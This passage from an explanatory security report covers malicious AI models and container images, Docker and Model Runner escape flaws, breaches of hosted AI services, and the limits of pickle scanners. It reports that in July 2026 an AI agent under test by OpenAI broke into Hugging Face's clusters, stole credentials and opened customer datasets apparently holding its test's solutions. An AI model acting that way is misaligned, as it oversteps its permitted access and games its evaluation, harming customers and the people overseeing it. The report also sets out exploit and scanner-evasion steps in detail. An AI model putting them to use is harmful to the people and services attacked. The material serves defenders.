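| The same uploads, real-world malware only | 2 | 105,000 | 19 | Ali and Case |
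| Copy of Hugging Face, 2024 | 91 | about 705,000 | 129 | *Models Are Codes*, Ali and Case |
| Docker Hub images, 2020 | 42 | 2.2 million | 19 | Kapelinski and colleagues |
| Docker Hub images, 2021 or earlier | about 6,400 | 4 million | 1,600 | *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* |

One of the two Docker Hub rates is more than 80 times the other, probably because the researchers counted different things. In the study with the higher rate, 44% of the malicious images were connected with cryptocurrency mining. Another 20% contained hacking tools, which some people download on purpose. A further 23% contained flatmap-stream, a malicious JavaScript package that publishers may have included unknowingly.

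Newer research does not settle how common malicious images are. Kapelinski and colleagues listed 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories in 2026 and scanned the 52,895 images that other people most depend on. They checked for known vulnerabilities, exposed passwords and unsafe settings, but not for malware.

### The risk of a single download

The chance that a particular download is malicious differs from these rates, because people don't choose repositories at random. On Docker Hub, 113 repositories account for 60.6% of all pulls in the registry's history, while 95% of repositories have had fewer than a thousand pulls each. Most lookalikes and lures get few downloads, so the average risk per download is usually lower than the risk per repository. The fake Qwen2 model from March 2026, for example, had 108 downloads. By comparison, Kellas and colleagues found that models available only as pickles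 were downloaded more than 400 million times a month in early 2025.

An attack on a popular publisher, by contrast, can affect many pulls through a single repository. The 113 most popular repositories each receive an average of about 0.5% of Docker Hub's pulls. Docker advertises more than 11 billion pulls a month, so an attacker who controlled one of these repositories for a day could affect about two million pulls, even though only one repository in 12.7 million would be malicious.

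If the repository held a base image, the malware could also spread to images that other publishers built from it during that time. Alpine, a small version of Linux, has had 11.8 billion pulls, and images built on it have had about 71 billion more.

The risk also depends on what a person is looking for. If Hugging Face had about 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar and five were malicious, the rate was about one in 1,300, or 500 times the rate for all repositories. This estimate is rough because the count of 6,500 is from July, the malicious models are from November, and the scan may have missed other malicious models. But someone who tries many uncensored models from unknown accounts clearly takes a greater risk than someone who only downloads models from the companies that made them.

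### Vulnerable images are far more common than malicious ones

A vulnerable image contains legitimate software with a known security flaw, which does no harm unless an attacker can reach the software and exploit it. A malicious image contains harmful code that someone included on purpose, and starting the container may be enough to run it. News reports about dangerous Docker images are often about vulnerable ones.

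In June 2026, Kaspersky published an analysis of 100 randomly chosen Docker Hub images with up to a million downloads. It found critical vulnerabilities in 64 of them, and only one image in ten was fully up to date (Davison, 2026, *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities*). Kapelinski and colleagues found critical vulnerabilities in 93.4% of the images they scanned. They combined three vulnerability scanners, which together find more than any one alone. Neither study shows that any of these images was malicious.

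Kaspersky's experts point out that frequent updates remove old flaws but make users more likely to pull a version that an attacker has tampered with. The Trivy attack endangered users who automatically fetched "latest", while those who stayed on version 0.69.3 were safe. Kaspersky recommends staying with versions known to be good and scanning the final image for malware.

### What download counts and likes can tell a user

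Automated systems may account for most of a model's downloads, so a high count does not mean that many people have used the model and found it safe. A harmless test model on Hugging Face, fxmarty's *tiny-dummy-qwen2*, had 275,297 downloads in one month in early 2025, although it had an empty description and a single like. Automated downloads may also explain much of the count for the cryptocurrency miner's `qwen2-tiny`, which had a similar name.

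Attackers can also create false popularity, as they almost certainly did for the fake Privacy Filter. Likes are also unreliable, because one person can register hundreds of accounts. Kapelinski and colleagues found practically no correlation between a Docker Hub image's pulls and its number of known vulnerabilities, so popularity there doesn't indicate good maintenance either.

Download counts usually overstate how many people an attack has harmed, but they can also understate it when a company downloads an artifact once and copies it from its own mirror to hundreds of machines.

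When an attacker takes over a real publisher's account, the project's popularity is real, but earlier versions earned it. Users had trusted Trivy and KICS long before the attackers uploaded anything.

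## What can an attacker reach on a personal workstation?

A developer's computer is one of the worst places to run a malicious download because it usually holds keys to the employer's systems as well as private files. When someone loads a model directly in Python, any code in it can immediately read all of this. A container normally keeps such code away from the user's files, and Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine. But researchers found several ways past these barriers in 2026, and a common Docker setting on Linux lets any program the user runs gain administrator access.

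### What a developer's account holds

A program that runs under a developer's account can usually get at:

- SSH keys, which log in to servers and code repositories. The owner can protect a key with a passphrase, but many people use a helper program that keeps the unlocked key in memory, and other programs under the same account can then use it too.
- Tokens for cloud services and registries. Command-line tools often save these in the home folder so that the user doesn't have to log in every time.
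- Browser sessions. A browser stores a small file, or cookie, which proves that the user has already logged in. An attacker who copies it can often use the account without the password or the second login step.
- Source code, often with passwords in the configuration files next to it.
- Private data, such as documents, photos, saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

Secrets also end up in places where few people would look. In 2025, Docker fixed three flaws that caused Docker Desktop to write them to its log or diagnostic files. Two exposed environment variables, and the third exposed expired Docker Hub tokens.

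One token can be enough to get into an employer's systems. An attacker who finds a developer's token for the company's code repository can copy the private code and search it for more passwords. If the token also allows changes, the attacker can alter the company's build instructions. The build system then runs those instructions with its own credentials, which may allow it to publish images or change the company's cloud servers. The company can block this attack by requiring a second person to approve every change, as long as the build system doesn't run unapproved changes with the same credentials. Tokens that expire quickly or work for only one project also help.

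### Python, a Linux container and Docker Desktop

A Python virtual environment only keeps the libraries of different projects apart, so malicious code in a model can still reach these files. The code can also add a line to the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, which lets it run again even after the user deletes the model.

A container on Linux starts with the files from its image and any folders that the user mounts. Docker (2023) considers running software in a container generally more secure than running it without one, and this is clearly true for the user's files. An attacker needs a dangerous launch option or a flaw to read an SSH key that the user has not mounted.

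If the attacker does escape the container, the result can be worse than with a model loaded in Python. The Docker daemon normally runs as root, so an escape often gives the attacker control of the whole machine, not just one account. The container also shares the machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw can give programs inside it extra privileges. In May 2026, Docker began to block one of the kernel's encryption interfaces because programs in containers could exploit such a flaw through it.

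Docker Desktop, the usual way to run Docker on a Mac or Windows PC, runs the daemon and containers in a Linux virtual machine. An attacker who escapes a container through a flaw in runc or NVIDIA's toolkit therefore reaches the virtual machine, which holds the other containers and their secrets, but does not directly reach the Mac or PC.

This is a real improvement, but the virtual machine still has several connections to the Mac. Developers want to edit code on the Mac and run it in a container, so Docker Desktop lets containers use folders from the Mac. The `docker` command on the Mac sends instructions to the virtual machine and copies files back. Docker Desktop can also run AI models on the Mac itself and let containers use them. Since 2025, researchers have found serious flaws in all of these connections.

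The first, CVE-2025-9074, allowed a malicious container to send commands to Docker even if the user had not mounted the Docker socket. The container could then start other containers and use them to reach the user's files. Docker's Enhanced Container Isolation, an extra layer of protection for companies, did not stop the attack. Docker fixed the flaw in version 4.44.3 in August 2025.

### Why the "docker" group amounts to administrator rights

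On Linux, the Docker socket belongs to root, so an ordinary user has to put `sudo` before each Docker command to run it as administrator. To avoid this, many people add their account to a group called "docker", which some distributions create automatically when Docker is installed. Members of the group can use the socket directly. According to Docker, the group "grants root-level privileges to the user".

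The danger is that every program the user starts has the same access. Suppose a user who belongs to the group loads a malicious model in Python:

1. The model's code runs under the user's account. It cannot change system files, and it does not know the administrator password.
2. The code asks the Docker daemon to start a container with the computer's entire disk mounted. The daemon does not ask for a password, because the user belongs to the group.
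3. The code is root in the new container and can change any file on the disk. It can read other people's files or install a program that starts with the computer.

None of these steps exploits a flaw, so an update will not prevent them. On such a machine, loading a stranger's pickle file as an ordinary user is in practice nearly as dangerous as loading it as root.

Users can avoid this by continuing to use `sudo`. Docker also describes how to open a password-protected terminal session that has the group's access without giving it to programs outside that session. This helps only if the user doesn't load untrusted models in the same session. Users can also run Docker in rootless mode.

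### Four flaws from 2026

| Flaw | What the user has to do | What the attacker gets | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-17106 | Copy something out of a running malicious container with `docker cp` | The ability to write any file that the user can write | Docker Engine 29.7.0, Docker Desktop 4.86.0 |
| CVE-2026-41567 | Run a malicious image, then send a compressed archive into the container | Root on the machine where the daemon runs | Docker Engine 29.5.1 |
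| CVE-2026-5817 | Run a malicious container or model on a Mac that uses Docker Model Runner with vllm-metal | The user's account on the Mac | Docker Desktop 4.68.0 |
| CVE-2026-5843 | The same, but with MLX instead of vllm-metal | The user's account on the Mac | Docker Desktop 4.71.0 |

Developers use `docker cp` to fetch test results, logs and finished programs from containers. The daemon packs the files into an archive, and the `docker` command unpacks it on the user's side. Imperva's *CopyEscape* explains how a program in the container can exploit this to write files outside the folder that the user chose:

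1. The daemon goes through the files and notes that one item is a folder.
2. The attacker's program replaces that folder with a symbolic link to a place outside the container, such as the folder where Linux keeps its programs.
3. The daemon adds the link to the archive. It still treats the item as a folder, so it also adds a file that is supposedly inside.
4. The `docker` command checks where the link leads, but it makes a mistake. It checks a harmless path that it has put together itself, and then creates the link with the attacker's original target.
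5. The `docker` command unpacks the file, and the operating system follows the link and writes the file where the attacker wanted it.

The attacker has to replace the folder at the right moment. Imperva managed this reliably by putting a large file just before the folder. When the daemon opened the large file, the operating system notified Imperva's program, which then had enough time to replace the folder.

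Docker Desktop's virtual machine does not prevent this attack, because the `docker` command unpacks the archive on the Mac. For example, the attacker can overwrite the user's terminal startup script with code that will run the next time the user opens a terminal.

On Linux, the attacker can write to the user's files, or to any file if the user runs the command with `sudo`. In Imperva's demonstration, `sudo docker cp` replaced runc with a script, which Docker later ran as root. If the user belongs to the docker group, an attacker could probably become root without `sudo` by overwriting the user's startup script and running Docker commands from it.

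Someone investigating a suspicious container might use `docker cp` to collect evidence, which would set off the attack. Imperva therefore advises stopping the container first, so that no program in it can make the switch, and copying suspicious files to a disposable account or virtual machine.

Imperva reported the flaw on April 11, but Docker Engine had no fix until July 30 and Docker Desktop had none until August 10. The first fix broke some legitimate uses, so Imperva recommends Docker Engine 29.7.2 instead of 29.7.0. Demonstration code for the attack is public.

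### Is pulling an image enough?

Docker's security announcement describes CVE-2026-17106 as a flaw in `docker cp`. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026), which Docker also wrote, describes a more general flaw in go-archive, the library that unpacks the archives. The affected functions include those for image layers, which are also archives, so an attacker might be able to overwrite files on a computer that only pulls an image.

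It is unclear from the record whether pulling an image is enough for the attack to work. The record rates the attack as requiring a deliberate action by the user, but pulling an image is also such an action. The first fix prevented people from pulling certain legitimate images, so Docker uses the library for at least some pulls.

However, Docker on Linux has long unpacked images in a process confined to one directory, using separate versions of these functions that Moby's *package chrootarchive* documents. That directory is the top of the file system for the process, so a link to `/usr/bin` in a layer leads to a `usr/bin` folder inside the directory, not the computer's real one. The `docker cp` command had no such protection when it unpacked files for the user. On new installations, containerd normally unpacks images with its own code instead.

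Pulling an image is therefore almost certainly not enough to exploit this flaw in Docker on Linux, including the Linux virtual machine in Docker Desktop. Other programs that use go-archive without the confinement may be vulnerable when they unpack an untrusted archive, so their developers need to update the library.

Pulling an image can still do harm. Red Hat describes an old flaw, since fixed, that let an image overwrite the host's files while Docker was unpacking it, even if nobody ran it. The flaws Docker fixed in 2026 that required only a pull include several less serious ones, which let a crafted image use up the computer's memory, processor time or disk space.

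### A decompression program from the attacker's image

CVE-2026-41567 also involves `docker cp`, but in the other direction. If a user sends a compressed archive into a container, the daemon may start a separate program to decompress it. Before the fix, the daemon looked for that program in the container's file system instead of the host's. An attacker could put malware in the image under the name of a common decompression program, and the daemon would run it as root on the host.

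According to GitHub's *GHSA-X86F-5XW2-FM2R* (2026), copying a file in the normal way is safe because the `docker` command sends it uncompressed. The attack works only if the user pipes an xz or gzip archive into `docker cp`, or if a program sends one through Docker's programming interface. A person might never send a compressed archive by hand, but an automated script that loads data into containers could do it every day.

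Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a virtual machine, so the malware should become root there and not on the Mac or PC. On an ordinary Linux workstation, it gains control of the whole computer.

People who cannot update can block these uploads with an authorization plugin, an add-on that decides which requests Docker accepts. They need Docker Engine 29.3.1 or later, because Docker fixed a way to bypass such plugins in that release.

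Docker fixed two other `docker cp` flaws with this one in May, and another on November 24. The November flaw, CVE-2026-135124, affects people who mount a folder read-only to protect it. While a user copied files into a container, a program inside it could make the folder writable, and the copied files could then change the folder's contents on the host. Version 29.10.1 fixes this.

### Docker Model Runner

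Docker Model Runner is the part of Docker Desktop that downloads and runs AI models. Two of the programs it can use to run models on Macs, vllm-metal and MLX, ran directly on the Mac, outside Docker Desktop's virtual machine and without any other isolation.

vllm-metal always set `trust_remote_code=True` when it loaded a model's tokenizer, so any Python file that came with the model could run under the user's account without the user's consent (NVD, *CVE-2026-5817 Detail*). Similarly, the MLX-LM library ran any Python file named in the `model_file` entry of a model's `config.json` without asking for permission (NVD, *CVE-2026-5843*, 2026).

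A user could trigger either attack by downloading a malicious model. A malicious container could also trigger either one, because containers can send requests to Model Runner over Docker's internal network. The container sent Model Runner a request to download the attacker's model, then sent it a question. Model Runner loaded the model on the Mac and ran the attacker's code there. The user only had to start the container with ordinary settings.

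The Model Runner flaws are more dangerous than the two in `docker cp` for people with a vulnerable setup, because the user doesn't have to copy anything or choose an unusual option, and the code gets past both the container and the virtual machine. The attack works only on a Mac where Model Runner is on and vllm-metal or MLX is available. For people who cannot update, MITRE's *Docker Model Runner container-to-host code execution via unsandboxed trust_remote_code* (2026) recommends turning Model Runner off or running only trusted containers.

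Docker fixed the vllm-metal flaw on April 7 and the MLX flaw on April 27. It had fixed two others in Model Runner in February and March. There are no public reports of criminals using any of the four flaws in the table.

### Ollama, LM Studio and coding agents

Many people run models at home with Ollama or LM Studio and never use Docker. On a Mac or a Windows PC, both programs normally run under the user's account, and neither puts the model in a container or a virtual machine by default. Ollama does start a separate process for the model, but that process has the same permissions as Ollama. If a malformed GGUF file exploits a bug in the loader, the attacker's code can read the user's files, just as code in a malicious pickle file could.

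Ollama is better protected on Linux, where its standard installer creates a separate account for it. Code that takes over Ollama there cannot normally read the user's SSH keys, though it can connect to the internet and read the conversations that pass through Ollama. Users lose this protection if they start the Ollama server by hand, because it then runs under their own account.

These programs mostly use GGUF files, but on Macs LM Studio can also run MLX models, using the same MLX-LM library as Docker Model Runner. The public record of the MLX flaw covers only Docker Desktop, and it is unclear whether other programs that use the library block the dangerous `model_file` entry. Users can check for that entry in `config.json` before loading an MLX model from a stranger.

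The risk grows considerably when the user connects a coding agent, which runs under the user's own account and may carry out instructions from an altered chat template or a backdoored model. Ollama's separate account on Linux does not help, because Ollama only generates the text of a command and the agent runs it.

A coding agent also needs access to much of what an attacker wants. It reads the source code, often uses the developer's saved login for the code repository, and may have access to email or internal company documents. If the user belongs to the docker group, the agent can become root with a single Docker command.

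Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. This protects users who read and understand each request, but people who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them carefully, and some turn the requests off. Running the agent in an isolated environment without the user's keys is safer, although the user still has to be careful with the files it produces. Docker's own sandboxes for coding agents had the `docker cp` flaw too, so until August 2026, copying an agent's work out of one could let an attacker write files elsewhere on the computer.

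## What can an attacker reach in a hosted AI service?

An attacker who escapes the space a hosted AI service gives one customer may reach the private models, prompts and passwords of many others. Wiz demonstrated this at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP in 2024 and later at DigitalOcean, in tests it reported to each company. In July 2026, a real intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's internal clusters, although the company says the intruder opened only five datasets of customer content.

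### Why the attacker can simply sign up

Powerful GPUs are expensive, so many companies use those of a hosted AI service. They upload a model, a container image or a training program, and the service runs it. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by the model-hosting company Replicate, says that running users' code is a big part of the company's business. A service that offers training has to run its customers' programs, so it cannot limit customers to uploading files that contain only numbers.

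In 2024, Hugging Face let users run pickle models on its servers even after its own scanner had marked them as dangerous. The company said it had considered banning the format, but many people still used it, so it chose to scan the files, display warnings and strengthen the isolation around running models.

An attacker can upload a model like any other customer and include malicious code in it. The attacker can also keep the model private, as Wiz did in its test at Hugging Face, so that no other user can notice it.

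The attack then usually has three steps:

1. The attacker's code runs in the customer's container, as the service intends.
2. It finds credentials there, or something that the container shares with the rest of the service, such as a network or a database. Alternatively, it uses a container escape and searches the host.
3. With these, it reaches other customers' data or the software that the provider uses to control everyone's containers.

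According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, Kubernetes can make the third step easier because it connects the provider's control software with the customers' containers through shared machines, identities and networks.

### Hugging Face, 2024

Wiz copied GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and changed its pickle file so that loading it opened a reverse shell. Wiz then uploaded the modified model and requested a prediction through Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets people try a model without installing it. The shell opened in a container on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

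Amazon's virtual machines can get temporary credentials from a metadata service, a service at a local address that gives a machine information about itself. Hugging Face's setup let containers use that service too. Without needing to escape its container, Wiz obtained the machine's credentials and exchanged them for a Kubernetes token, which let it list the containers in the cluster and read secrets.

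Wiz says in its article that it could have reached other customers' models this way, but in a shorter summary it says that it did reach them. The article describes the secrets in detail but doesn't describe any other customer's model, so the more cautious claim is safer to rely on.

The second problem was in Spaces, where customers host applications by supplying a Dockerfile. Wiz found that the finished application ran in a well-isolated container, but the commands that build the image ran in a different environment connected to an internal registry. That registry held other customers' images, and Wiz could download or overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application with a malicious version.

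Wiz recommended blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring a login for the internal registry. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run. It also began using Wiz's commercial products to look for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings.

### Replicate, 2024

Replicate packages models as container images. In *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz researchers describe uploading a malicious image and running commands as root inside its container. The container had no special privileges on the host and no Kubernetes token, so the method used on Hugging Face would not have worked.

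Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share a network connection. Replicate ran one of its own programs, director, in the same pod as the model to send the model instructions. Director had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue of requests from many customers. Wiz did not know the queue's password, but director had already logged in, so Wiz inserted its own commands into that connection.

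Each request in the queue contained the customer's prompt and an address where Replicate would send progress updates. To avoid accessing a stranger's data, Wiz planned its test around a request from another of its own accounts. It replaced the address with that of its own server, which then received both the prompt and the model's answer and could alter the answer. An attacker could have done the same to any customer's request.

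Replicate had known this traffic needed encryption but thought the isolation of its containers gave it more time, overlooking the shared network. On February 2, 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's report, it removed the network permissions that the attack required, and it encrypted the traffic from February 20. nickstenning and colleagues report that Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

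### SAP AI Core, 2024

SAP, which makes business software, offers AI Core, a service for training and running models. Wiz began with an ordinary customer account and started a container through the normal procedure. SAP blocked most dangerous settings, including running as root, and a network filter kept the container from reaching SAP's internal systems.

However, customers could choose any other user number for their container. Wiz chose the number that the filter itself used, and because the filter ignored its own traffic, the container could now reach the internal network. Several systems there required no password:

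- A logging system revealed the Amazon keys to its storage, which held logs from customers' containers.
- Six shared file systems contained code and training data, sorted into folders by customer.
- A server for installing software revealed passwords for SAP's internal registry, with permission to change images. It also accepted new software from anyone, so Wiz used it to start a container with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

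With those rights, Wiz could read the secrets that customers had stored in AI Core to let the service fetch their data. Wiz demonstrated this with the keys in its own account, which gave access to its Amazon storage, an SAP database and Docker Hub. An attacker with other customers' keys could have used them to reach systems unrelated to AI Core.

SAP released its first fix on February 16, 2024, three weeks after the report. Twelve days later, Wiz reported two new flaws that bypassed it, and SAP did not finish fixing everything until May 15. Wiz argues that getting past the network filter would have been a minor incident if the internal systems behind it had required passwords.

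### DigitalOcean and the shared GPU flaw

The three providers above had each made different mistakes, but many providers use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Wiz therefore tried to attack several of them through CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit flaw that lets a malicious image reach the host's files.

In their August 2025 presentation *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho describe using their own image to escape to the host at DigitalOcean's Paperspace service. There they found Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. The credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models.

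They also returned to Replicate, and this time they escaped from the container and found the password to the central queue on the host. Replicate's earlier repairs had closed the first route to the queue, but encrypting the connection could not stop an attacker who controlled the machine at one end of it.

Riancho, Ben-Sasson and Shustin (2026) say in their talk summary that all the major AI platforms they tested were susceptible. They discuss only two by name, and Wiz elsewhere refers to "multiple" platforms, so the share of the industry affected is hard to judge. The researchers reported the problems and worked with NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix them.

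### Google's Vertex AI, 2026

Providers have since fixed these vulnerabilities, but researchers keep finding others. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes one in 2026 that let an attacker replace a customer's model during its upload to Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models.

Google's Python library first copied the model to a temporary storage area with a predictable name. An attacker could create an area with that name in their own Google account beforehand. The library checked that the area existed but not who owned it, so it copied the model into the attacker's storage area. The attacker's program then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it, and Unit 42's program did this in less than 1.5 seconds.

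When the customer deployed the model, the replacement ran the attacker's code, which stole an access token. With the token, the attacker could read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and the names of the tables in the customer's database. Unit 42 read such models only in its own test environment, so this doesn't show that the token would have given access to another company's models.

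The attack worked only if the customer had not specified a storage area and the default one did not exist yet. Google completed the fix on April 15, 2026, within six weeks of the report. But the flaw was in a library that customers install themselves, so they need to update it to version 1.148.0 or later.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes uploaded datasets. This software followed instructions in the dataset's configuration, so datasets, like models, can carry attacks.

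Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that a malicious dataset had run code in two ways. The company gave more detail on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first method made the software return files from its own container, including passwords and access tokens. The second ran code through a malicious template in Jinja2, the language most chat templates use.

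From there, the agent took control of the host, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. One stolen credential gave access to several clusters because a setup error had given its account full administrator rights, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains. The agent also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code.

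The five customer datasets it opened appear to have contained solutions to the security test OpenAI had given it. It also read an internal database and records of searches. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports three partial datasets instead of five, based on a separate review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces, and no unauthorised changes to its source code. Its published container images and packages matched the expected digests.

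The agent may have been able to do more than these findings describe. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a malicious package does not mean the intruder lacked permission to publish one. This agent was looking for test answers, but someone who wanted to spread malware might have used the same access very differently.

Hugging Face closed both entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes. Its security tools had detected parts of the attack, but nobody had connected the signals in time. According to Red Sky Alliance, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because it could not always distinguish harmless test code from hidden malware.

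The agent had also taken credentials from the cloud metadata service. Wiz had reported two years earlier that this was possible in another part of Hugging Face. Noze says Hugging Face blocked containers' access to the metadata service throughout the cluster only after the 2026 breach, so the earlier fix apparently did not cover the systems that process datasets.

The agent worked quickly, taking about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, but it used ordinary security holes. A capable human could have found and exploited the same ones, according to Hugging Face's report, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

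### How the damage compares with a workstation

In a hosted service, malicious code starts in a container that holds little worth stealing, and the attacker needs another flaw or an insecure setting to get further. The provider may also have a security team watching for intruders. On a laptop, malicious code often starts with access to the victim's files, so an attacker who wants one person's passwords can steal them more easily there.

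But a successful attack on a service can affect far more people. At Replicate, a single queue handled requests from many customers, and those requests could contain personal or confidential information. Customers can become victims without making any mistake, because the attacker's model runs in the attacker's own account.

The attacker can also steal private models, which may have been expensive to train and can reveal confidential information from their training data. A workstation might hold a few such models, whereas a large service holds those of many companies. The "millions" of private models and applications in Wiz's warnings are those that providers store, not those that its researchers could open.

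Tampering could do the most damage. Someone who can overwrite images in a provider's registry can send malware to other customers and to the people who use their applications. The attackers who altered Trivy and KICS first had to obtain the publishers' credentials, but at Hugging Face in 2024, any customer who found the internal registry could have overwritten its images. Customers might take longer to notice a small change to a model's answers than malware, because they expect some wrong answers.

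Moving a suspicious model from a laptop to a hosted service therefore protects the laptop, but not the data and keys that the customer has given the service. It is safer to test untrusted models in a separate account that has no such data or keys.

### What a customer can ask of a provider

Customers decide which models they run, what data and keys they upload, and when they update the provider's software on their own computers. Hugging Face advises them to use models only from trusted sources, avoid pickle in live systems and protect their accounts with a second login step. It considers moving away from pickle a shared responsibility. But avoiding pickle does not protect a customer from someone else's malicious model on the same service. Only the provider can separate customers from each other, and customers usually cannot check how well it does so.

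They can ask specific questions, however:

- **What do we share with other customers?** A provider may advertise "dedicated" machines but still use a common queue, registry or build system. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier between customers, such as a separate virtual machine for each.
- **What can a customer's container reach on your internal network?** The answer should cover the metadata service and any system that does not require a password.
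- **Which of our keys do you store, and who can read them?** Customers can reduce the danger themselves by supplying keys that open only the necessary data and expire soon.
- **How quickly do you update GPU software?** A flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit can affect every customer whose containers share a host.
- **Who tests your isolation, and when would you tell us about a problem?** SAP's flaws became public almost six months after Wiz reported them. Hugging Face announced its 2026 breach three days after the agent's last recorded action, before it knew whether the agent had reached customers' data.

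Wiz publishes a framework called PEACH that customers can use to examine how well a service separates them from one another. A large company may be able to negotiate a contract that commits the provider to this separation, sets a deadline for reporting breaches, and gives the company access to logs of who opened its models. Small customers rarely have that much influence. In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, Brackett (2026) calls for government policies that would make cloud providers more transparent and accountable.

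After a breach, customers should replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity, as Hugging Face recommended in July. They should also replace any keys to other systems that they stored with the provider, since an attacker who copied them can keep using them after the provider has repaired its machines.

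## How much do scanners and restricted loaders catch?

Scanners find most of the attacks their developers already know about, but researchers keep getting past them, and some scanners flag many harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loading protects users better. In one test it blocked all 84 malicious models, but it also refused to load 95 of the 252 harmless ones. The usual scanners for container images look for known flaws in legitimate software, so a new malicious program may pass without a warning.

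### How a pickle scanner works

Loading a pickle file can call functions, and the file normally contains the name of each one. A scanner can therefore look for dangerous functions without loading the file:

1. It finds the pickle inside the model file, which is often a ZIP archive.
2. It goes through the instructions in order, without carrying them out, and notes the name of every function that the file would import.
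3. It compares these names with a list.

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, has a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, has a list of permitted functions and warns about everything else. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses to check uploads, has both kinds of list. Hugging Face displays functions that are on neither list and leaves users to decide whether they are safe.

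Users often have to make this decision. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up Hugging Face's results for 8,859 pickle models from popular, recently created repositories. About a third were labelled "caution", and 21 were labelled "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) warn that people may stop reading warnings if they see many about harmless models.

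### nullifAI, the damaged file that still ran

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell. Picklescan had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

The models used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them first.

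The pickles inside were also damaged. The malicious instructions came before the damage, so Python opened the reverse shell before it reached the damaged part and stopped with an error. Picklescan, however, looked for dangerous functions only if the whole file was valid.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan warned about the intact file. When the researchers damaged the file near its end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the damaged file still wrote the text.

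ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to find dangerous functions in damaged files. According to CyberScoop, the researcher who analysed the models said they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

Errors are still a weak point of scanners. Liu and colleagues found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, and seven of them worked against all four scanners they tested. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 135 groups of artificial pickle and PyTorch files. ModelScan classified 67 groups, all correctly, but failed to analyse the other 68, of which 48 were malicious. A company that scans models automatically should therefore block any file that its scanner cannot finish analysing.

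### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

If a scanner blocks the Python function that runs shell commands, an attacker can look for another function that calls it and passes it text. The pickle file then names only the second function, which may sound harmless. Python and its popular libraries contain many thousands of functions, and each new version can add more.

Scanner developers also can't forbid every function an attacker might use, because harmless models need some of them. One example is `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses it to rebuild parts of the network.

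Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in library and three common add-on libraries for functions that would help an attacker. They used a program that traces how data moves through code and a language model that wrote and tested attacks, and they found 133. Most of these functions could run code or read or write files, and a few could connect to a network or help with other attacks. The best of the four scanners, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of the functions, and the others missed nearly all of them.

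They also found that scanners often fail at the first step, finding the pickle. Five machine-learning libraries could load pickles packed in 22 different ways, such as inside an archive within another archive. In 19 of these, all four scanners missed the pickle, even though it called one of the best-known dangerous functions.

Some developers have since improved their scanners, including Protect AI, which also paid the researchers $6,000. In 2026, Ali and Case tested newer versions of several scanners on 15 functions, some well known and others from Liu and colleagues' research. ModelScan caught seven, Picklescan 11, ModelAudit (another open-source scanner) 14, and Fickling all 15. Fickling caught them all because it flags nearly everything, including most harmless models.

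### Why test results differ so much

The table combines results from three sets of test models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of malicious models that the tool missed or allowed to load. The second is the share of harmless models that it flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | What it does | PickleBall set (84 malicious, 252 harmless) | DITTO set (92 malicious, 959 harmless) | ShadowPickle set (3,000 malicious, 3,000 harmless) |
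|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Checks function names | 11% / 6% | 8% / 5% | 100% / 0% |
| Picklescan | Checks function names | 6% / 6% | 0% / 29% | 100% / 0% |
| Fickling | Checks function names | 98% / 100% | 1% / 99.5% | 0% / 94% |
| DITTO | Examines how a model uses each function | not tested | 0% / 0.7% | not tested |
| `weights_only` | Restricts loading | 0% / 38% | not tested | 32% / 2% |
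| PickleBall | Restricts loading, with rules for each library | 0% / 20% | not tested | not tested |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 48% / 0% | not tested | 11% / 0% |
| ModelShield | Watches the model load and run | 44% / 0% | not tested | not tested |

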